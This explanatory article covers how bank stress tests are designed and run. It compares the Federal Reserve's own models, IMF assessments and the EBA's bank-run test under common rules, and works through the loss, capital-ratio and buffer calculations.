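# Who runs the models in bank stress tests, and what it implies for testing AI: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

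## What is a bank stress test, and what does it mean to run one?

A bank stress test is an estimate of how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. It starts from a scenario, which is an imagined path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Models translate that path into losses and income at each bank. Supervisors in many countries have run such tests regularly since the financial crisis of 2007–09, and some use the results to decide how much capital a bank must hold.

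Supervisors differ over who should do the modelling. A supervisor can run its own models on data from the banks, or have each bank run its own models and report the results, and many arrangements fall in between. Governments that evaluate advanced AI models now face a similar choice between testing the models themselves and checking the tests that developers run.

### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank funds its loans and securities mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits and bonds. The rest, its capital, belongs to its shareholders. For example, a bank might have $100 million of loans, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay its depositors in full. A $10 million loss would wipe out the capital and leave the bank owing depositors $2 million more than its remaining loans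 are worth.

Banks also set aside provisions, which are reserves for the loan losses they expect, while capital covers unexpected losses. Toronto Centre's *Supervisory Stress Testing* (2024), a primer for financial supervisors, sets out this distinction.

The capital that absorbs losses first is common equity tier 1, or CET1, which consists mainly of common shares and retained profits. Supervisors compare it with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond of the same size:

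CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

The 32 banks in the latest US test had a combined CET1 ratio of 12.8% at the end of 2025, according to June results from the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026). The regulatory minimum is 4.5%, plus further buffers. The banks' risk-weighted assets came to about $12.6 trillion, so the ratio implies roughly $1.6 trillion of CET1 capital.

### From a scenario to a ratio

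In the same US test's "severely adverse" scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The scenario has 28 published variables in all, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a proposal to open the models and scenarios to public comment.

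For most types of loan, the step from these variables to losses goes through one formula:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that the borrower stops paying during the period. Loss given default is the share of the balance that the lender does not recover, and exposure at default is the balance when the borrower stops paying.

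Suppose a company has drawn $600,000 of a $1 million credit line. Companies in trouble often draw more before they default, so a modeller might assume this one would draw half of the unused $400,000, which makes the exposure $800,000. In an ordinary year, with a 1% probability of default and a 30% loss given default, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.30 × $800,000 = $2,400. In the stress scenario, the probability might rise to 5% and the loss given default to 40%, which raises the expected loss to $16,000. The company will either default or not, so the bank won't lose exactly $16,000 on it, and the figure is useful only as part of a sum over thousands of loans.

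The scenario changes the inputs to the models. Modellers use past data to estimate how defaults moved with unemployment or bond spreads, then apply that relationship to the scenario's path for those variables. Property prices affect how much a bank recovers when a borrower defaults. If a bank has lent $10 million against an office building that would fetch only $8 million in the slump, it stands to lose 20% of the loan. This method assumes that borrowers in the next recession will behave much like borrowers in earlier ones, a limitation the Federal Reserve acknowledges in its own models.

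The Federal Reserve projected $625 billion of loan losses for the 32 banks over nine quarters, or 6.9% of average loan balances. The rate was 17.1% on credit cards and 1.5% on first mortgages. Losses on trading, securities and other items brought the total to $708 billion.

Banks still earn money in a recession, though, and a stress test has to count that too. Pre-provision net revenue (interest and other income minus running costs) was $719 billion. Provisions for loan losses used up $635 billion of it and other losses about $83 billion, leaving a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion.

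Yet the combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2% before it climbed back to 12.7%. This is largely because of timing. The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Modeling Framework* explains that banks take trading losses in the first quarter and their provisions must cover the next four quarters of loan losses, while revenue comes in throughout the test. The low point is what counts, because a bank that runs out of capital in the fourth quarter gets no benefit from profits in the ninth. The fall to that point, here 1.6 percentage points, is called the capital depletion.

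The bottom half of the ratio hardly changed because the Federal Reserve assumes a static balance sheet, in which a bank's size and mix of business stay fixed during the scenario. A real bank would probably cut lending to protect its ratio. The assumption is there so that a bank cannot "shrink to health" on paper while households and companies go without credit.

The combined figure also doesn't show how widely the banks differed. First Citizens' projected ratio fell from 11.2% to 6.7%, whereas the ratio at Charles Schwab, which has few risky loans, stayed above its starting level throughout the projection.

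### The tasks inside "running" a test

Running a stress test involves at least eight tasks, which different parties can do. The table compares the 2026 test with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, the test US supervisors carried out on the 19 largest banks in early 2009. Toronto Centre describes the 2009 test in detail.

| Task | US crisis test, 2009 | Federal Reserve test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
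| Choosing the scenario | Supervisors | Federal Reserve, after public comment |
| Setting the method | Supervisors gave loan categories and indicative loss rates; banks had room within them | Federal Reserve |
| Supplying data | Banks | Mainly banks |
| Building the models | Banks and supervisors, separately | Federal Reserve, with some inputs from banks' own models |
| Calculating | Banks first, then supervisors | Federal Reserve |
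| Challenging the result | Supervisors questioned banks' estimates | A separate Federal Reserve team reviews the models; banks can ask for reconsideration of their capital requirement |
| Publishing | Supervisors, bank by bank | Federal Reserve, bank by bank |
| Acting on it | Ten banks had to raise $75 billion | Normally sets part of each bank's capital requirement; the Federal Reserve has frozen that part until 2027 |

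The 2009 test combined the two types. Banks produced the first estimates. Supervisors raised or lowered them, then used their own models to produce another set of figures before the final number was set.

One party can even build the models while another does the calculations. Toronto Centre reports an arrangement in Mexico in which the supervisor works out the probabilities of default and the losses given default under the scenario, and the banks apply them to their own loans. It would be hard to say who "ran" that test without looking at who did each task.

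The Federal Reserve's test is close to the supervisor's end of the range, but it too uses figures from the banks. To estimate trading losses, it uses the banks' internal model results for how the value of their positions responds to market moves, according to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025). That document still describes most of the current test because the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the 2025 models, with a few changes, while it reviews public comments.

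### Two meanings of "top-down" and "bottom-up"

An annex to *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017), a survey of practice by the Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, defines the standard terms. In a supervisor-run or top-down test, an authority uses its own framework of data, scenarios, assumptions and models. In an institution-run or bottom-up test, a bank uses its own framework, either for its own purposes or because a supervisor has told it to run the test.

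The annex calls a bottom-up test constrained when supervisors also impose a common framework on the banks. Usually the supervisor sets the scenario, the method, the reporting templates and limits on what banks may assume. Some supervisors set much tighter constraints than others. In the Basel Committee's survey, more than half of the authorities gave banks mostly high-level guidance for such tests, others gave prescriptive instructions, and leaving the method entirely to the banks was the least common choice. Toronto Centre calls a test hybrid when it combines data and models from both supervisors and banks.

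In some countries, "bottom-up" and "top-down" refer to the level of detail in the data, regardless of who does the calculating. A bottom-up calculation starts from individual loans or other fine detail and adds them up, while a top-down calculation starts from aggregates, such as a bank's total mortgage book.

The Federal Reserve runs the models in its stress test, which makes the test top-down in the Basel Committee's main sense. But it projects losses on large corporate loans one loan at a time, using the borrower's industry, country and credit rating and whether the loan has collateral. It also projects losses on first mortgages loan by loan, using the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The mortgage data come from its *FR Y-14M*, a report that large banks file every month. These loan-level projections are bottom-up in the other sense, which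 refers to the level of data.

A bank can also run its own test from portfolio totals. *Stress-testing banks* (Baudino, Goetschmann and colleagues, 2018), which compares practice in four jurisdictions, defines "top-down" and "bottom-up" by who performs the test, and allows a top-down test to use either bank-level or aggregated data. This convention is more useful for comparing supervisors because it separates who runs the test from how detailed the data are. A top-down test may miss the detail of a particular bank because its data are coarse or because the supervisor uses standard models, and better reporting could fix only the first problem.

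### How the tests became routine

Banks themselves began stress testing in the early 1990s, mostly in small exercises to check the risks on their trading desks. The Basel Committee wrote stress tests of trading portfolios into its capital rules in 1996 and asked for broader internal tests in 2004, but Baudino and colleagues report that most banks' models were still under development when the crisis began. Each bank also chose its own scenario and method, so supervisors could learn little about the banking system by adding up the results.

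Tests of whole banking systems came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which set up the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999 to check countries' financial health. By mid-2018 it had produced 346 assessments across 173 jurisdictions, with stress tests as a key component. But before the crisis, supervisors rarely used stress tests when dealing with individual banks, according to Toronto Centre.

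The US test of 2009 changed that. Investors had stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported and could not tell solvent banks from insolvent ones. Supervisors published their method and, two weeks later, the results for each bank, including any capital shortfall. Markets calmed, and the test has had a good reputation since. The US Treasury had also promised to supply capital to banks that could not raise it, so it is hard to say how much of the calm came from the published results.

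European supervisors ran their own tests from 2009. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Union's banking regulator, has led EU-wide tests since 2011, and US supervisors have tested large banks every year since then. In a 2016 Basel Committee survey of 31 authorities, most supervisory tests took place at least once a year.

### Why the aim matters

A stress test that helped to end a panic may not be a good model for an annual test. Baudino and colleagues distinguish microprudential tests, which judge whether an individual bank needs more capital, from macroprudential tests, which assess the banking system as a whole. They treat crisis tests, which have to do both at once, separately. They argue that an authority should decide early why it wants a test and how it will use the results, and design everything else around that.

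Who should run the models depends partly on the test's aim. In a systemic crisis, losses at one bank spread to others, for instance when a bank sells assets quickly and pushes down prices for everyone. A bank that models only its own balance sheet cannot see these effects, and the Basel Committee found that authorities most often study them with top-down tests. To test whether one large, complicated bank understands its own risks, Toronto Centre prefers a bottom-up test, which can draw on the bank's knowledge of its exposures and hedges and also shows whether the bank can carry out the exercise.

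In a crisis, the authority needs a clear capital threshold and results for named banks, and outsiders must believe those results. The case for publishing results is less clear in normal times, and authorities in the Basel Committee's survey disagreed about it, partly because publication may lead bank managers to focus on public relations.

Some countries deal with competing aims by running separate tests. In Japan and Switzerland, the central bank tests the system as a whole while the supervisor tests individual banks. But the aim alone does not determine the design. The Federal Reserve and the EBA both publish bank-level results that supervisors use in decisions about capital, but the Federal Reserve relies mainly on its own models, while the EBA has the banks run theirs.

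## How do the Federal Reserve and the IMF test banks with their own models?

The Federal Reserve writes the models that help determine how much capital the largest US banks must hold. The IMF also uses its own models to assess banking systems, but it does not supervise banks and depends on national authorities for much of its data.

### What the banks supply and what the Federal Reserve calculates

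The US test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, including the US arms of foreign banks. Many of the smaller groups take part only every other year, so the Federal Reserve (2026) tested 32 banks in 2026 and 22 in 2025. According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Final Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test* (2026), some groups must also run their own tests under a separate rule.

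Banks begin by filing data on regulatory forms. These cover their loans, often one by one, as well as their securities, trading positions, revenues and costs. The Federal Reserve then combines the data with the scenario in its own models. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*, an index of the published documents, divides the model documentation into five groups:

- credit risk models, which project losses on loans
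- market risk models, which cover trading positions, securities and loans that a bank carries at market value
- an operational risk model, for losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures
- revenue models, which project interest, fees and running costs
- aggregation models, which turn all of this into provisions, profits and capital ratios.

The revenue models rely heavily on each bank's recent record. If a bank's interest income has been strong lately, the models project more of it under stress. These projections strongly affect the result because revenue offsets losses.

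For banks with large trading or custody businesses, the test adds an abrupt move in market prices, the default of the bank's largest counterparty, or both. Ten banks faced at least one of these in 2026. Their trading and counterparty losses came to $37 billion, only 5% of all projected losses, while loans accounted for most of the total.

Some of the modelling is very simple. For loans that banks carry at market value, the Federal Reserve decided in February 2026 to assume that a lender loses 50% of the exposure when a borrower defaults, even if that bank has historically recovered more than half its money. It also assumed that companies in default will have drawn 65% of the credit that was still unused. On a $1 million credit line with $600,000 drawn, the exposure at default would be $600,000 + 0.65 × $400,000 = $860,000, and the loss would be $430,000.

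### How the mortgage model works

The model for first mortgages is more elaborate. It tracks each loan from quarter to quarter and estimates the chance of each thing the borrower might do next. A borrower who is up to date can keep paying, fall behind, or pay the loan off early, while one who has fallen behind can catch up or default.

These estimates depend on the scenario as well as the details of the borrower and the loan. Suppose a borrower owes $250,000 on a house worth $300,000, so the loan is 83% of the house's value. House prices fall by 30% in the 2026 scenario, which would lower the value to $210,000 and raise the ratio to 119%. If the borrower then lost their job, they could no longer pay off the loan by selling the house.

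The model turns the inputs into a score for each possible outcome, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called a multinomial logit:

score of an outcome = constant + coefficients × loan characteristics + coefficients × scenario variables

probability of an outcome = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all outcomes

The scores in this example are invented. In an ordinary quarter, a borrower who is up to date might score 0 for continuing to pay, −3 for paying off early and −4 for falling behind. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 0.050 and 0.018, which sum to 1.068, so the chance of falling behind is 0.018 ÷ 1.068, or 1.7%. In the stress scenario, unemployment and the lower house price might raise the score for falling behind to −3. The score for paying off early might drop to −4, because few lenders would refinance a loan larger than the house is worth. The chance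 of falling behind would then be 4.7%.

Repeating the calculation for later quarters, including those in which the borrower is already behind on payments, gives the probability of default over the whole test. If that probability were 5% and the lender expected to lose 30% of the $250,000 balance in a default, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.30 × $250,000 = $3,750, or 1.5% of the loan. The average loss rate on first mortgages in the 2026 results was also 1.5%.

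The Federal Reserve estimates the coefficients from the history of a large pool of loans made by many lenders, rather than estimating a separate set for each bank. Two borrowers with the same characteristics therefore get the same probability of default, whichever bank lent them the money. The banks' results still differ because they hold different loans. Among banks with such mortgages, projected loss rates ranged from 0.9% at Ally and Wells Fargo to 2.8% at the US arm of Royal Bank of Canada, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

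Choosing which characteristics should count is partly a matter of policy. In some US states, called judicial states, a lender must go through the courts to seize a house, which slows foreclosure. The 2025 version of one loan model treats two otherwise identical loans differently if only one of the properties is in a judicial state. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Changes to the Stress Test Modeling Framework* would remove this difference by giving every loan the same value, the share of all loans in the portfolio that are in judicial states.

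Suppose the projected loss is $4,000 on a loan in a judicial state and $3,000 on an otherwise identical loan elsewhere, and that 40% of loans are in judicial states. Under the proposal, both loans would have a projected loss of about $3,400. The total for the portfolio would hardly change. But if the Federal Reserve calculates the share across all banks, a lender concentrated in judicial states would look a little safer, and one with no loans there would look a little riskier. The change would make treatment more uniform but discard some information about where each bank lends.

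### Why every bank gets the same coefficients

Under its 2019 modelling policy, the Federal Reserve seeks projections that are independent, comparable across banks, simple where possible, and conservative. Using the same coefficients for all banks directly supports independence and comparability.

Independence means that the Federal Reserve should form its own view of a bank's losses and avoid the bank's own estimates where it can. A bank might claim that its borrowers default less often than similar borrowers elsewhere. If so, the reason could be careful lending, but it could also be luck or a few good years that are a poor guide to a recession. A single bank's history often contains one severe downturn or none, so the Federal Reserve would have trouble telling these explanations apart even with honest data. Pooling data across banks gives the models many more defaults to learn from.

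Using the same models for every bank makes the results comparable, because differences between banks then reflect their portfolios and revenues rather than their modellers' choices. But the models miss real differences in skill. A bank that is unusually good at helping struggling borrowers catch up is assumed to perform at the industry average.

Simple models are easier for outsiders to follow, and their mistakes are easier for staff to find. Conservatism matters most where the data are poor. If a bank's data on a portfolio are too deficient to use, the Federal Reserve can, under its policy, assign a high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile across banks. This also gives banks a reason to report properly.

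The Federal Reserve's policy is to apply a median loss rate to portfolios too small to matter much. Standard rates like this probably explain why ten of the 32 banks in the 2026 results have a projected credit card loss rate of exactly 17.4%, since ten separate calculations would be unlikely to produce the same figure.

Projected loss rates still vary widely between banks, even when the model uses the same coefficients for all of them. American Express had a projected card loss rate of 9.5%, compared with 22.7% for Goldman Sachs. For commercial and industrial loans, the rates ranged from 3.4% at Deutsche Bank's US arm to 48.5% at Morgan Stanley. The Federal Reserve attributes such gaps to differences in the loans.

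The Federal Reserve's test is also not fully independent of the banks. Its counterparty model leaves out governments with a rating equivalent to AA− or better, and since February those ratings have come from the banks' internal systems. When banks rate a government differently, the Federal Reserve uses the median, which limits the influence of any one bank.

The Federal Reserve has also made some models more sensitive to how individual banks work. The credit card model now covers more of the agreements in which a bank shares profits or losses with a partner, such as the retailer named on the card. The staff cost model accounts for how much of a bank's staff pay comes as commissions and shares, which tend to shrink in a bad year. Both models use data on each bank's circumstances but apply the same rules to every bank.

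### From the low point to a capital requirement

The projected fall in the CET1 ratio feeds into a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), a critique of the test, gives the formula in one line:

stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (maximum projected fall in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of dividends)

The dividends are those the bank plans to pay, measured as a share of its risk-weighted assets. They count because a bank may keep paying shareholders for a while after a recession begins. The buffer is added to the 4.5% minimum, and the eight US banks that regulators class as globally important also face a surcharge. If a bank's ratio drops below the total, automatic limits apply to its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

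First Citizens did badly in the 2026 test, with its projected ratio falling by 4.5 percentage points. If its planned dividends came to 0.2% of risk-weighted assets, the formula would give a buffer of 4.7% and a total requirement of 9.2%. Wells Fargo's ratio fell by 1.4 points. Even with dividends of 0.5%, the sum would be only 1.9%, so the 2.5% floor would apply.

The floor matters for many banks. In the 2026 results, 20 of the 32 banks had a projected fall of less than 2.5 points, before counting dividends. A somewhat better or worse result would not change the requirement for a bank well below the floor.

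### The 2026 results

A high loss rate on loans does not always mean a large fall in capital, as four banks from the 2026 test show.

| Bank | Loan loss rate | Revenue before provisions ($ billion) | Loan loss provisions ($ billion) | Starting CET1 ratio | Lowest CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | 20.7% | 25.5 | 16.7 | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Capital One | 17.1% | 64.8 | 78.3 | 14.3% | 11.0% |
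| JPMorgan Chase | 6.7% | 118.6 | 95.0 | 14.6% | 12.6% |
| DB USA (Deutsche Bank) | 4.2% | −0.5 | 0.8 | 22.6% | 14.4% |

Synchrony, which issues store credit cards, had the highest loan loss rate, but its capital ratio barely moved because its projected revenue more than covered the losses. Deutsche Bank's US arm had a low loss rate but the largest fall in capital ratio, 8.2 percentage points. Its projected revenue did not cover its running costs, so every loss came out of capital. It started from a very high ratio and still ended far above the minimum. Seventeen of the 32 banks were projected to make a loss before tax.

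The combined fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in other recent tests, although the scenario was not clearly milder. GDP fell by 4.6%, compared with 7.8% in the 2025 test, and house prices fell by 30% instead of 33%. But commercial property prices fell by 39% instead of 30%, share prices fell by 58% instead of 50%, and the extra interest that riskier companies pay on their bonds rose by more than in 2025.

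The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that loan losses increased, partly because banks had expanded their lending by around 10% during 2025. Higher projected interest income more than offset the increase, because banks had earned more in the past year and interest rates fell less in the new scenario. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points in the previous year's scenario. The group of banks tested also changed, so the two years are hard to compare exactly.

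The Levy Economics Institute note argues that this result makes the banks look stronger than they are. High interest rates increase banks' income, which the test counts. They also reduce the market value of the bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already own, which capital ratios reflect only partly. The scenario also has rates falling as unemployment rises, so it leaves out a recession in which inflation keeps rates high.

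The published figures give this argument some support. The test counts changes in the value of some securities at the largest banks and at those that choose to include them. But because rates fell in the scenario, those changes were gains, and they were the main part of an item that added $42.6 billion to projected capital. A scenario with persistently high rates would have tested the opposite case. How much worse the results would have been is hard to know, and one scenario can't cover every kind of recession. Still, when one institution chooses both the scenario and the models, any risk it leaves out is missing from every bank's result.

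None of the June figures changed a bank's capital requirement. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it can calculate new ones with models that reflect public comments. Board member Michael Barr voted against the extension. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) called the existing buffers outdated and wanted the new results to set the requirements, as the normal rules provide.

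The freeze had mixed effects on the banks. *DFAST 2026*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that 23 of the 30 banks with an earlier result lost less capital than in their previous test. It also found that the freeze denied 16 banks a possible cut in their buffers but spared First Citizens an increase.

### The 2025 proposals are now final

On September 29, 2026, the Board adopted two final rules by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed (Federal Reserve, 2026). The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, which banking groups had pressed for, partly through a lawsuit. The fullest account is 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

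The first rule commits the Federal Reserve to inviting comments every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. It also changes the test calendar. The Federal Reserve (2025) had proposed to start the test from banks' positions on September 30 instead of December 31, to allow time for comments. Banks with large trading books will now face two market shocks each year, and the one that produces the larger loss will count.

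The second rule will base a bank's buffer on the average result of its last two tests, to reduce swings from year to year. If a bank's capital fell by 4 points in one test and 3 in the next, the average would be 3.5. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment.

The Board also opened a new consultation on its model of non-interest income, such as fees from advising companies or managing investments. The aim is reportedly to capture how banks with different businesses earn this money. The Federal Reserve is thus still adjusting how much detail about individual banks its common models should include.

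### How IMF staff test banks they do not supervise

The IMF's tests are part of the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which it usually runs with the World Bank in developing countries. An assessment of financial stability is compulsory every five or ten years for 47 jurisdictions with important financial sectors, and other countries can ask for one. A visiting team studies the country's banks, supervision and crisis planning.

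The team can't order a bank to file anything. The IMF's founding treaty requires member countries to supply economic data, but not information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individuals or companies. A country can therefore lawfully withhold data on individual banks, even in a compulsory assessment.

The IMF team has to negotiate access to bank data before it can settle on a method. In the easiest case, the national supervisor shares its confidential data on each bank under an agreement about who may see the data and what the IMF may publish. Some authorities remove the banks' names first. Others let IMF staff use the data only on the supervisor's premises, or run the IMF's calculations themselves and pass on the results.

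If none of this is possible, staff use banks' published accounts and commercial databases. These usually show total loans, bad loans, profits and capital, but give much less detail on when a bank's bonds mature, which risks it has hedged or how likely each group of borrowers is to default. A test on public data may therefore estimate ordinary loan losses reasonably well but interest-rate risk poorly. The data are better when the authority runs the calculations, but IMF staff can't open the files to check whether a strange result comes from a real weakness or a reporting error.

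The IMF's calculation resembles the Federal Reserve's but is usually less detailed. Staff write a scenario based on the country's main risks, such as a property slump or a collapse in export prices. Some countries have not had a banking crisis for decades, so they have little data on how their borrowers behave in one. Staff may then use data from other countries, but this assumes that borrowers there behave similarly.

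IMF staff can often compare their results with others. The central bank or supervisor may run its own models on the same scenario, and so may the largest banks. When the scenario is the same, differences in the results must come from the data, the models or the assumptions. The assessment's technical report typically lists the banks covered, the source of the data and the assumptions made for each test.

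Suppose IMF staff project that a banking system's CET1 ratio will fall by 5 percentage points, while the central bank projects a fall of 3. The two teams compare assumptions and find that IMF staff assumed the cost of market borrowing would rise by 2 points, and the central bank assumed 1. If the banks' market borrowing equals half their risk-weighted assets, the extra point costs them 0.5% of risk-weighted assets a year, or 1.5% over three years before tax. This would explain 1.5 points of the 2-point gap. The teams could then debate whether a 2-point rise is realistic and look for the source of the remaining half point.

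No rule determines whose estimate prevails when the tests disagree. IMF staff publish their own estimate and can explain why it differs, and the authorities can set out their view in the report. Agreement between the tests is some reassurance, but less than it may seem if they all use the same reports from banks. If banks have been slow to recognise bad loans, every model will start from figures that make the banks look healthier than they are. The work on supervision may show how far the team can trust those figures.

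### What happens after a bad result

The IMF normally publishes results for the banking system or for groups of banks, without naming individual banks. If the results are poor, it can recommend that the supervisor raise capital requirements, collect better data or examine certain loans more closely. The government and the supervisor decide whether to act, and the IMF can ask about progress in its regular consultations with the country. This applies even to powerful supervisors such as the Federal Reserve, which is one of the authorities IMF staff advise when they assess the United States.

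In its test, the Federal Reserve can require data from banks, publish each bank's result by name and turn the projected loss into a capital requirement. These powers make its models much more consequential than the IMF's, so a mistake in them does more harm and banks have a strong reason to contest the details.

Some critics would loosen the link between a bank's test result and its capital requirement. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, argues that the test has become too hollow to set capital requirements. Appel would use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses, challenging banks' assumptions and pressing for corrections. The IMF uses stress tests in a similar way but, unlike the Federal Reserve, has no authority to make a bank respond.

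## How does the European Banking Authority have banks run the test under its rules?

In the EU-wide stress test, each bank uses its own models to project most of its losses. The EBA's rulebook, which is more than 200 pages long, limits what the bank may assume, and the bank's supervisor then challenges the figures. The test runs about every two years, most recently in 2025, and the next is due in 2027.

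### Who does what

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the European Central Bank (ECB) write the adverse scenario, working with national central banks, supervisors and the EBA. The ESRB is an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The ECB also directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

The EBA writes the method and the templates, which are large spreadsheets that every bank fills in. It also answers banks' questions about the rules and sets minimum standards for supervisors' checks. At the end, it publishes each bank's results.

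The banks do the calculations and send them to their supervisors. In the 2025 test, the EBA made supervisors responsible for judging whether each bank's data, assumptions and results were reliable. The ECB did this for 51 of the 64 banks, and national authorities for the rest. Supervisors also decide what to do about a bad result.

So the EBA does not decide any individual bank's final figure. If one country's supervisor were more lenient than another's, that country's banks would look stronger even though they had followed the same rules. The EBA tries to limit this by sending supervisors statistics on all the banks' submissions, so they can spot unusual figures.

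The ECB runs a parallel test on smaller banks under its supervision, with the same scenario and a slightly simpler method. In 2025 it covered 45 banks. The ECB's results combine these with the euro-area banks in the EBA's test, for a total of 96, and differ somewhat from the EBA's results for 64 banks across the EU and Norway.

### What a bank fills in

The EBA published draft rules for the next test, *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), for comment in June. Banks will start from their balance sheets at the end of 2026 and project the following three years, once under a baseline scenario of normal growth and once under the adverse scenario.

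For loans, the templates follow an accounting standard called IFRS 9, which sorts loans into three stages:

- Stage 1 loans are healthy, and the bank sets aside provisions for the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months.
- Stage 2 loans have become much riskier since the bank made them, and it must provide for expected losses over their whole remaining life.
- Stage 3 loans are in default or close to it.

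A loan can therefore reduce a bank's capital long before the borrower stops paying. Suppose a €1 million loan has a 2% chance of default in the next year, and the bank would lose 40% of the balance in a default. In stage 1, the provision is 0.02 × 0.40 × €1 million = €8,000. If the scenario moves the loan into stage 2, and the chance of default over its remaining life is 7%, the provision rises to €28,000.

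In the templates, the bank enters its loans by stage and country, the share that will move from each stage to another every year, and the loss rates. These inputs come from the bank's models. Formulas built into the spreadsheet, which are the same for every bank, then calculate the new totals and provisions.

Banks must also assume "perfect foresight", meaning they treat the scenario's full path as known from the start. First-year provisions for stage 2 loans therefore already reflect the bad years that follow. This is one reason losses in the test tend to come early. In the 2025 test, the banks' yearly charge for bad loans rose from €46 billion in 2024 to €188 billion in the first year of the scenario.

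### The static balance sheet

The EBA calls its approach a constrained bottom-up test with some top-down elements. The broadest constraint is the static balance sheet, which the Federal Reserve also assumes. When a loan matures, the bank must assume that it replaces it with a similar one, with the same currency, original maturity and credit quality. The bank can't assume that it will leave a weak market, change its business model or raise new capital.

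Under the rule, a loss-making subsidiary stays in the test for all three years if its sale has not closed by December 31, 2026, even if the bank has already signed a contract to sell it. The EBA allows no exemptions, even for banks carrying out a restructuring plan agreed with the European Commission.

This makes the results less realistic for a bank that is about to change. But supervisors would otherwise have to judge dozens of management plans, all of which would presumably look effective.

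### Three limits on optimism

The EBA adds caps on many kinds of income, and floors under costs, losses and risk-weighted assets.

The first example is a cap on income from client trading. A bank's trading desks earn money from clients who buy and sell through them. In a market panic, clients may trade more and accept worse prices, so a bank could argue that this income would rise in a crisis. Whatever the bank argues, the 2027 draft caps the projection at 80% of its average client revenue over the past three years. If that average was €1 billion, the bank can count no more than €800 million.

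The level of this cap matters a great deal. In the 2025 test, the market shock initially cost banks €187 billion, but client income reduced the total market loss over three years to €98 billion, according to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* (2025). An error in projecting client income could therefore greatly affect the overall result.

The draft also limits how far banks can assume they would cut costs, such as bonuses and staff, in a recession. Projected administrative expenses can't fall below their 2026 level, apart from approved adjustments for one-off items and changes in exchange rates.

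This floor prevents banks from projecting lower costs in euros, but it does not make costs keep up with inflation. In the ECB's *2025 stress test of euro area banks* (2025), the 96 banks projected that their administrative expenses would grow by only 2.6% over three years, while prices in the euro area rose by 10.1%. Part of the gap came from a stronger euro, which made foreign costs cheaper, and part from lower bonuses, but the banks were still projecting a substantial cut in real terms.

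The third example is the floor on risk-weighted assets. Provisions reduce the recorded value of loans, so a bank might project that its risk-weighted assets would shrink in a recession, which would make its capital ratio look better. The EBA requires banks to keep projected risk-weighted assets at or above their end-2026 level. It applies the floor separately to loans whose risk weights come from the bank's own models and to loans with standard weights.

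Suppose a bank has €10 billion of CET1 capital and €80 billion of risk-weighted assets, all from lending, so its ratio is 12.5%. It calculates €60 billion of those risk-weighted assets with its own models and €20 billion with standard weights. Under the scenario, it loses €2 billion of capital. It projects that the modelled amount will fall to €54 billion and the standard-weight amount will rise to €22 billion.

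| | Bank's projection | After the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Loans weighted by the bank's models | €54 billion | €60 billion |
| Loans with standard weights | €22 billion | €22 billion |
| Total risk-weighted assets | €76 billion | €82 billion |
| CET1 capital | €8 billion | €8 billion |
| CET1 ratio | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Capital depletion | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |

The floor adds 0.7 points to the capital depletion without changing the bank's losses. Because it applies to each group separately, the bank can't use the fall in one to offset the rise in the other.

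Several other rules in the draft work in a similar way.

| Item | Rule in the adverse scenario | What a bank might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Net interest income | Can't rise above its 2026 level, before the effect of new bad loans | Higher interest rates will increase its earnings |
| Cost of funding | Must rise by at least a set share of the increase in government bond yields | Its lenders will stay loyal |
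| Loans in default | Can't recover, and the bank can't release the provisions against them | Some borrowers will start paying again |
| Losses from fraud, lawsuits and similar events | Usually at least the 2022–26 average times a stress multiplier | Its past losses were bad luck |
| Income from leasing out equipment | Falls by 10% from its 2026 level | Customers will renew their leases |

Some of these rules are harsher than reality. For example, the method assumes that borrowers who default never catch up, though some do. In the 2025 test, bad loans at the ECB's 96 banks rose from 1.7% of the total to 5.8%, which the ECB describes as an upper bound for this reason.

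A cap or floor also discards information. If ten banks have different prospects for trading income but all hit the cap, their results will differ only because their past revenues do. The EBA accepts this loss because it has no simple way to tell a bank with good prospects from one with an optimistic model.

### Where the bank still has a choice

The bank has almost no choice on some items. The EBA prescribes the losses on government debt, and supervisors' formulas now determine most of the interest and fee income. The bank's own judgement matters most for losses on ordinary loans to companies and households, which are also the largest losses in the test. Credit risk accounted for €394 billion of the €547 billion that the 64 banks lost in the 2025 adverse scenario.

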